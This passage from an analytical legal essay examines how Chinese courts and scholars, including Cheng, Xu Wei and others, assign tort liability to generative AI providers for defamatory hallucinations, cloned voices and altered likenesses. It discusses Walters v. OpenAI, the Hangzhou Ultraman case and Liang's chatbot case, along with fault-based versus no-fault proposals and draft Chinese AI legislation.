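3. The user asks for facts to support a claim that Brian Lee committed a robbery on the evening of 25 March 2023.
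4. The user asks for a story about a man named Brian Lee who commits a robbery.

If the chatbot answers either of the first two prompts by accusing Lee of robbery, the accusation is a false statement of fact. The story is fiction, and the user knows that. If the user passes the story on without saying it is fiction, the user may be liable, but the company is not.

Cheng does not settle the case where a user asks the model for facts to support an accusation. The model may be inventing details for what looks like a creative exercise, or supplying false evidence to someone who already believes the accusation. His own test suggests an answer for most such cases, since an average reader who asks for facts and receives specific details not marked as invented will probably take them as true.

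### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Cheng discusses one American defamation case twice in his article and gets two facts about it wrong. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not access the internet, but after further attempts it generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters's lawyers say in their *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that ChatGPT also produced the full text of a complaint that did not exist.

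Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court, a Georgia state court, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Goldman quotes her decision at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cheng attributes the decision to the federal district court for northern Georgia. OpenAI had moved the case there, but the federal court sent it back, and by January 2024 the state court was ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

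Cheng also mistakenly supposes that only Walters saw the output, and uses the case to illustrate the problem of publication to the victim alone. Riehl asked the questions and read the answers, so the case resembles Zhang's question about Li, and on Cheng's own theory OpenAI had published the accusation. OpenAI argued that it had not, according to Radio Ink's *Georgia Judge Dismisses Salem Host’s AI Defamation Case* (2025). But Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists three other grounds for the judgment: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not shown fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

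Cheng's rule on publication still stands despite the mistake, because he derives it from the definition of reputation, but he loses his real example of output that only the victim saw. The corrected facts also raise a difficulty for his view that one reader is enough. He reasons that this reader already thinks less of the victim, but someone can read an accusation without believing it. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it. Xu Wei deals with this by treating false output as initial evidence of harm to reputation and letting the provider show that there was none, for example because the user did not believe the output.

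The decision also shows that the effect of a warning depends on which reader the court has in mind. Judge Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen repeated warnings. Such a reader would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Cheng's average reader may know much less, so a general warning would protect a provider less under his test. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who first admits that the story may not be true. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit hopeless, still observed that if such disclaimers are enough, there is little point in bringing such cases.

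### Altered portraits and cloned voices

Generated pictures and recordings can also damage a reputation, and Cheng applies the same tests to them as to text. They may infringe a person's rights in their face or voice even if they do not harm the person's reputation. Article 1019 of the Civil Code prohibits defacing a person's likeness or forging it by technical means. It also requires the person's consent to make, use or publish their likeness, unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1023 extends the rules protecting likeness to the voice, with any necessary adjustments.

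The Beijing Internet Court applied this protection to a voice actor surnamed Yin. A media company owned the copyright in recordings she had made for it, and gave the audio to a software company, which used one recording to build a text-to-speech product. Other businesses could get the product through a cloud platform. The court held that the law protects an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect its timbre, intonation and style with a particular person. Copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone Yin's voice. The media company and the software company had to pay damages. The business that used the voice in its own app had to apologise, but it did not have to pay damages because it was not at fault.

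Identifying the person is harder when the software removes the face. In another of the Beijing cases, a company took videos of a blogger surnamed Liao and replaced Liao's face to make templates for a face-swapping app. Viewers could still recognise the costumes, make-up and camera work, but the court found no infringement of likeness because these features are separable from the person. The company had still infringed Liao's personal information interests by processing Liao's facial information without consent. Ruan Shenyu (2026) criticises the courts' case-by-case approach to identification in *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准* ("Determining the identifiability of portraits in the age of AI"), an article from the same funded project as Cheng's. He would vary the test depending on whether the claimant's dignity, identity or commercial interests are at stake.

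Cheng cites a case between two members of a photography group on the messaging service WeChat. A man surnamed Sun used AI software to turn another member's profile picture into a cartoon with bare breasts, and posted it to the group. After she objected, he sent her more pictures privately, including one with three arms. The court held that the group post infringed her rights to her likeness and reputation, since other members recognised her and made crude comments. It held that the private pictures infringed her general right to dignity. The ruling fits Cheng's rule on publication and shows that abuse nobody else sees can still be unlawful.

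The court ordered Sun to apologise publicly and pay compensation for emotional harm. It described the software as a tool and the pictures as the result of Sun's own decision. That description fits deliberate abuse much better than it fits a false answer to an innocent question. The software's provider was not a defendant, but under Cheng's approach it would share liability with Sun if it knew or should have known what he was doing and did not stop him.

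## When a provider is at fault, and what legislation could add

Suppose again that a chatbot generates a false story about the actor Li evading tax, and a stranger reads it. Under Article 995 of the Civil Code, Li can get an order to stop without proving fault. For compensation, Cheng applies Article 1165(1), under which Li must prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

An order to stop may be easier to obtain than to carry out. A forum can delete a post, but a model usually doesn't store a finished sentence about Li that its provider could delete. Xu Wei points out that a falsehood can return even after the provider has taken steps against it, and he does not think the duty to take such steps is a duty to guarantee that they work. Cheng does not discuss how much an order to stop requires a provider to achieve.

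### Intent

Cheng describes three situations in which a provider acts intentionally. In the clearest, which he thinks is rare, a company builds a system mainly to produce insults or libels. A provider also acts intentionally if it knew or should have known that its training data or design would lead to defamatory output, and did nothing to prevent or correct it. The third situation is when the provider knew or should have known that a user was generating such material and did not step in. In that case, it has assisted the user's wrong and is jointly liable with the user under Article 1169.

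"Should have known" is an odd test of intent, since lawyers normally call someone negligent if they ought to have known something but did not. Cheng justifies the test on the grounds that Article 14 of the Interim Measures already obliges providers to deal with unlawful content and with users who break the law. But by his own summary, the duty to deal with unlawful content arises when the provider discovers it, so it does not cover a provider that merely ought to have discovered it.

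Xu Wei defines intent more narrowly. A provider knows that its model will produce some falsehoods but cannot foresee which ones, so he considers it negligent when a falsehood first appears, even if the provider broke the rules on labelling data. If the provider then ignores a notice, it may be acting intentionally. The distinction between negligence and intent can affect Li's award, because courts consider the degree of fault when setting it.

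### Negligence in two steps

Cheng defines negligence as failing to take care that one should and could have taken. He proposes an objective test because a provider cannot control every cause of a false answer, which may come from careless labelling, hallucination (models' tendency to generate plausible but baseless statements) or an outsider planting corrupt material in the training data.

The court first asks whether the provider breached a legal duty meant to keep output truthful or lawful. If it did, the breach itself counts as negligence. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL impose such duties, and administrative rules such as the Interim Measures set them out in more detail. A provider that labelled its training data without writing any labelling rules would be negligent under this test. Li would still have to show that the missing rules led to the false sentence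 about him.

This step gives regulators a good deal of influence over civil liability. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright infringement liability of generative AI platforms"), Xiong Qi (2025) objects that the Interim Measures implement public-law statutes and cannot directly govern a copyright dispute. Cheng can answer that in his scheme the claim rests on the Civil Code, and the rules only show what a careful provider does.

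He adds that these are duties of means, not of result. A carrier that promises to deliver a parcel owes a result, and breaches its duty if the parcel does not arrive. A doctor owes only means, and must treat a patient competently but does not have to cure him. Cheng holds that providers, like doctors, owe a duty of means, because their liability depends on fault and a duty of result would make it strict. A provider that did everything the rules require has not breached its duty merely because its system gave a false answer.

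Two months before the article appeared, Cheng drew the line differently in *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿*, a comment on Liang's case. He wrote that providers owe a duty of result for the toxic, harmful and illegal information that the law expressly bans, so generating it is enough to establish fault, and a duty of means only for accuracy. The two statements are compatible if defamation is a problem of accuracy. But Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits infringing other people's reputation alongside its ban on false and harmful information. If a defamatory answer counted as banned content, the provider would be at fault every time, and fault liability would in effect be strict liability. The March article favours the milder reading, though Cheng does not define the limits of banned content.

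If no statutory duty applies, or the provider has fulfilled its duties, the court moves to the second step and weighs the factors listed in Article 998: the occupations of both parties, the reach of the conduct, the degree of fault, and the purpose, manner and consequences of the conduct. Chinese lawyers call this a dynamic system, in which no factor is indispensable and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another. Cheng adds the type of service and the state of the technology when the harm occurred. The provider was negligent if it could have prevented the falsehood with the techniques then available.

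### Answers with and without web search

Cheng applies the second step differently depending on whether the user has switched on web search. Three answers to the same question about Li show the difference.

In the first, search is off, and the model writes the accusation from its parameters, the numerical values it learned in training. Cheng thinks hallucination is quite likely here and wants courts to take into account how hard it is to eliminate. Li will probably lose unless he can name a safeguard that the provider could have used.

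In the second case, search is on, and the answer repeats an accusation from a real news page and links to it. Cheng compares the provider to someone who republishes another person's report and must make reasonable checks under Article 1026. Under that article, courts consider, among other things, the source's credibility and the ability to check the report and the cost of doing so. He thinks a genuine, working address is enough, because no provider could verify the whole web. This is generous to providers, since on his reading a link to an anonymous gossip blog would protect them as well as a link to the tax authority's own website.

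In the third, the answer cites a page that does not exist. Cheng would find the provider negligent.

A harder case lies between the last two. Suppose the page is real and reports that the tax authority cleared Li, but the model's summary says that the authority fined him. Cheng's remark about working addresses seems to excuse the provider. However, he also finds negligence where an answer contains quotations or other assertions that appear in no source accessible online, which covers an invented fine. This rule would not cover the fine if a forum post had already made the same accusation. Cheng does not say so himself, but his argument about cost suggests that the provider should be liable even then, because comparing an answer with a page the system has just retrieved is much cheaper than finding out whether Li evaded tax.

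A provider could also benefit from the allowance for answers without search by not offering search at all. Cheng discusses only users who choose not to switch search on. If a provider did not offer it, a court could ask under his second step whether the provider should have done so as a safeguard.

### The Ultraman case in Hangzhou

Cheng supports his technology standard with a copyright judgment. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the parties were a rights holder and the operator of an image platform. The same rights holder sued a different company in the Guangzhou case about the superhero Ultraman.

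Users of the Hangzhou platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a general model to a particular subject. Other users could combine the add-on with a base model to produce close copies of the character. The platform argued that it only integrated open-source models, that users supplied the pictures, and that the safe harbour for platforms protected it.

According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the court found no direct infringement and no general duty to review uploads in advance. The platform was liable only if it was at fault for what its users did. The court found fault for several reasons:

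- The platform had adapted the open-source models for its customers and earned membership fees from the service.
- Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's home page.
- The add-on reproduced the character reliably, so the platform could foresee infringement in a way that it could not with ordinary random output.
- Its terms of service said that it would not review uploads, yet it blocked the material after the rights holder sued, which showed that it had been able to act.

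The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the rights holder appealed and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. Cheng attributes the passage he quotes to the Internet Court, but Xiong's references to both judgments show that the case number Cheng gives belongs to the appeal. It is therefore unclear from Cheng's citation which court wrote the passage.

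Under the passage, courts should consider the nature of the service, the current state of the technology, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, the available measures and their effect, and how liability would affect the industry. A provider is not at fault if it can show that an ordinary competitor would have had trouble noticing the infringement, or that it took measures that matched the technology of the time.

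The judgment supports Cheng's standard of care better than it supports the rest of his theory. The court held the platform liable for assisting its users, whereas Cheng treats a chatbot's answer as the provider's own act. In the quoted passage, the court also expected the provider to show that it was careful, which is closer to presumed fault than to the rule that Li must prove negligence.

Xiong would require less of providers in advance. He argues that they cannot predict which prompts will produce infringing output, so a court should expect them to modify the model only once a particular prompt reliably does so.

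### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

Song and Wang, writing on the website China Law Insight, date Liang's case to December 2025. After dismissing the promise of 100,000 yuan, the court had to decide on what basis the company could be liable for the chatbot's wrong answer about the university campus. It classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, which ruled out no-fault product liability. The court reasoned that the service had no specific purpose against which anyone could test its quality, that the information was not highly dangerous, that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control the information, and that no-fault liability might hold back the industry.

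Cheng praised the judgment, though the point about control is awkward for him unless controlling a system's design is enough to make the output the provider's own act.

The court then set out three duties of care. A provider must strictly review content that the law bans. It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. It must use common industry measures to make answers more reliable. The company had placed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no evidence that Liang had lost anything, and no causal link with any decision about applying to the university. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

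The decision is a weaker precedent for Li than it looks. Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking and suing, which are purely economic losses. The court said it could not infer unlawfulness from this kind of loss alone and had to look for a breach of duty. Reputation, by contrast, is an absolute right and has stronger protection. The warnings were also addressed to Liang, who could decide how far to trust the answer, while Li never sees the warnings on a stranger's screen.

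Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou Internet Court, defended fault liability in the same newspaper, arguing in part that no output is fully reproducible. But the Ultraman case shows that some output is consistent enough for a provider to foresee. If a chatbot makes the same accusation against Li in hundreds of conversations, his case looks more like the Ultraman case than like Liang's.

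### No-fault liability and presumed fault

Under Cheng's approach, Li has to find out what went wrong inside a company whose records he cannot see. Xu Wei argued in 2024 for no-fault liability for generative AI providers. In *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying who is liable for AI applications, and on what basis"), Zheng Zhifeng (2024) proposes no-fault liability only for high-risk AI. Fault would be presumed for limited-risk AI, and ordinary fault liability would apply to low-risk AI. He argues that no-fault liability adequately compensates victims of high-risk systems and fairly distributes the technology's risks. Whether this would help Li depends on how the law classified a general chatbot.

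Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, replies that calling an activity high-risk does not justify strict liability. In *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* ("Conflicts in the logic of liability in AI tort legislation, and how to correct them"), Xu Rongling (2025) makes the related objection that risk tiers are a tool of administrative law, while tort law has traditionally varied liability according to the right or interest harmed.

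Wu would keep fault as the general rule, limit presumptions of fault, and help victims through rules on disclosing evidence. Wu's proposal would fix the main weakness of Cheng's approach without changing the basis of liability. Li could use the provider's logs and complaint records to try to prove that the provider had a practical way to prevent the accusation.

Zhu proposes presuming fault for personal information processors, as Article 69 of the PIPL does, and this challenges Cheng more directly. Cheng accepts that a person can demand a correction of AI output under Article 46, which gives a right against processors. It is hard to see why a provider would be a processor when Li asks for a correction but not when he asks for damages. If Li can rely on Article 69, ordinary fault would matter mainly to companies suing over their reputations, since the PIPL protects only natural persons. Cheng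 could answer that Article 69 compensates harm to personal information interests and that reputation has its own rules, but he does not discuss the provision in his article.

Zhu also proposes that the provider and the user compensate the victim when nobody can establish whose conduct produced the false information. He would borrow this rule from Article 1254 of the Civil Code. When an object falls from a building and nobody can identify the person responsible, that article makes the occupants who might have caused the harm compensate the victim. Zhu's proposal seems harsh on a user who asked an innocent question, particularly as the provider may have a record of the prompt.

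### What a victim could recover

Xu Wei favours no-fault liability but argues for small awards. Under Article 1182, Li can base financial damages on his own loss or on the provider's gain, and the court sets a figure if neither can be calculated. Li may be unable to show that he lost work, and one false answer contributes almost nothing to a provider's profits. Xu Wei adds that such answers usually reach few people, that providers are normally only negligent, and that the state encourages the AI industry.

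Cheng would seldom award damages for emotional distress either. Article 1183 requires serious distress, and he thinks most cases don't cause distress that serious unless the provider did nothing after learning that the accusation was false. He would hold a user who spreads the accusation responsible for any further harm this causes.

Xu Wei proposes statutory damages, set within a range fixed by law, so that victims receive something without having to prove how much they lost. Taiwan's data protection law sets the range at 500 to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars per person for each incident. During the drafting of the PIPL, some suggested 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim, but the legislature feared the cost of mass claims. Xu Wei thinks generative AI will rarely harm many people at once, because each answer depends on someone asking a question. Yet he later describes the problem as many small infringements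 of many people's rights, and concludes that damages alone cannot deter them and that regulators must also impose penalties.

A correction may matter more to Li than the money. Xu Wei proposes that the provider send one to the users who received the false answer, if its records allow, or otherwise publish it on a dedicated page.

Cheng's promised article on causation and damage does not appear to have come out yet. His earlier work suggests that he would also be cautious on these questions. Xu Wei cites a 2023 article by Cheng and Zeng Jungang as opposing compensation for the mere risk of future harm after a personal information violation. Xu also cites Cheng's tort treatise in favour of keeping the requirement of serious distress.

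### A Chinese AI law

China still has no general AI statute. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, urged progress on one. In *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026) wrote that China had committed to more research on AI legislation and would move ahead with drafting.

Scholars disagree about whether it is time for a single AI law. Mei Xiaying (2025) argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic problems of AI legislation") that the time has not fully arrived, partly because the law's response to technology is limited and delayed. Wang Yi (2026) wants a dedicated law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trust") because the existing rules are scattered, with gaps and overlaps.

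*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft law written by scholars, would make a provider liable when its product or service causes harm and the provider has failed to fulfil its obligations under the law. For "critical" AI, the draft would presume fault. Other laws could cap compensation, but a cap would not protect a developer or provider of critical AI that acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

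For ordinary AI, the draft resembles the first step of Cheng's test without the second. A provider that met every obligation in the law but overlooked an obvious safeguard would be liable under Cheng's test, but not under the draft's own rule unless one of those obligations was broad enough to require the safeguard. For critical AI, the draft is stricter than Cheng's test.

Like the Civil Code, the draft has a notice rule for cases where a user commits a wrong through a service. Victims could claim punitive damages in serious cases if the wrongdoer knew of significant safety risks and did not take the necessary measures. If the provider or user had insurance, victims could claim directly from the insurer.

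Another scholars' proposal, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Law 2.0*, adopts presumed fault, according to Xu Wei.

Cheng does not seem to have taken a public position on a Chinese AI law, but his tort writing suggests he would want such a law to keep fault as the general rule. He ends the March article by asking courts to apply the Civil Code and other existing law carefully, and in his comment on Liang's case he approved of a judgment that took the state's support for the AI industry into account. He would probably see more value in precise duties of care, since under his test breaching such a duty already proves negligence.
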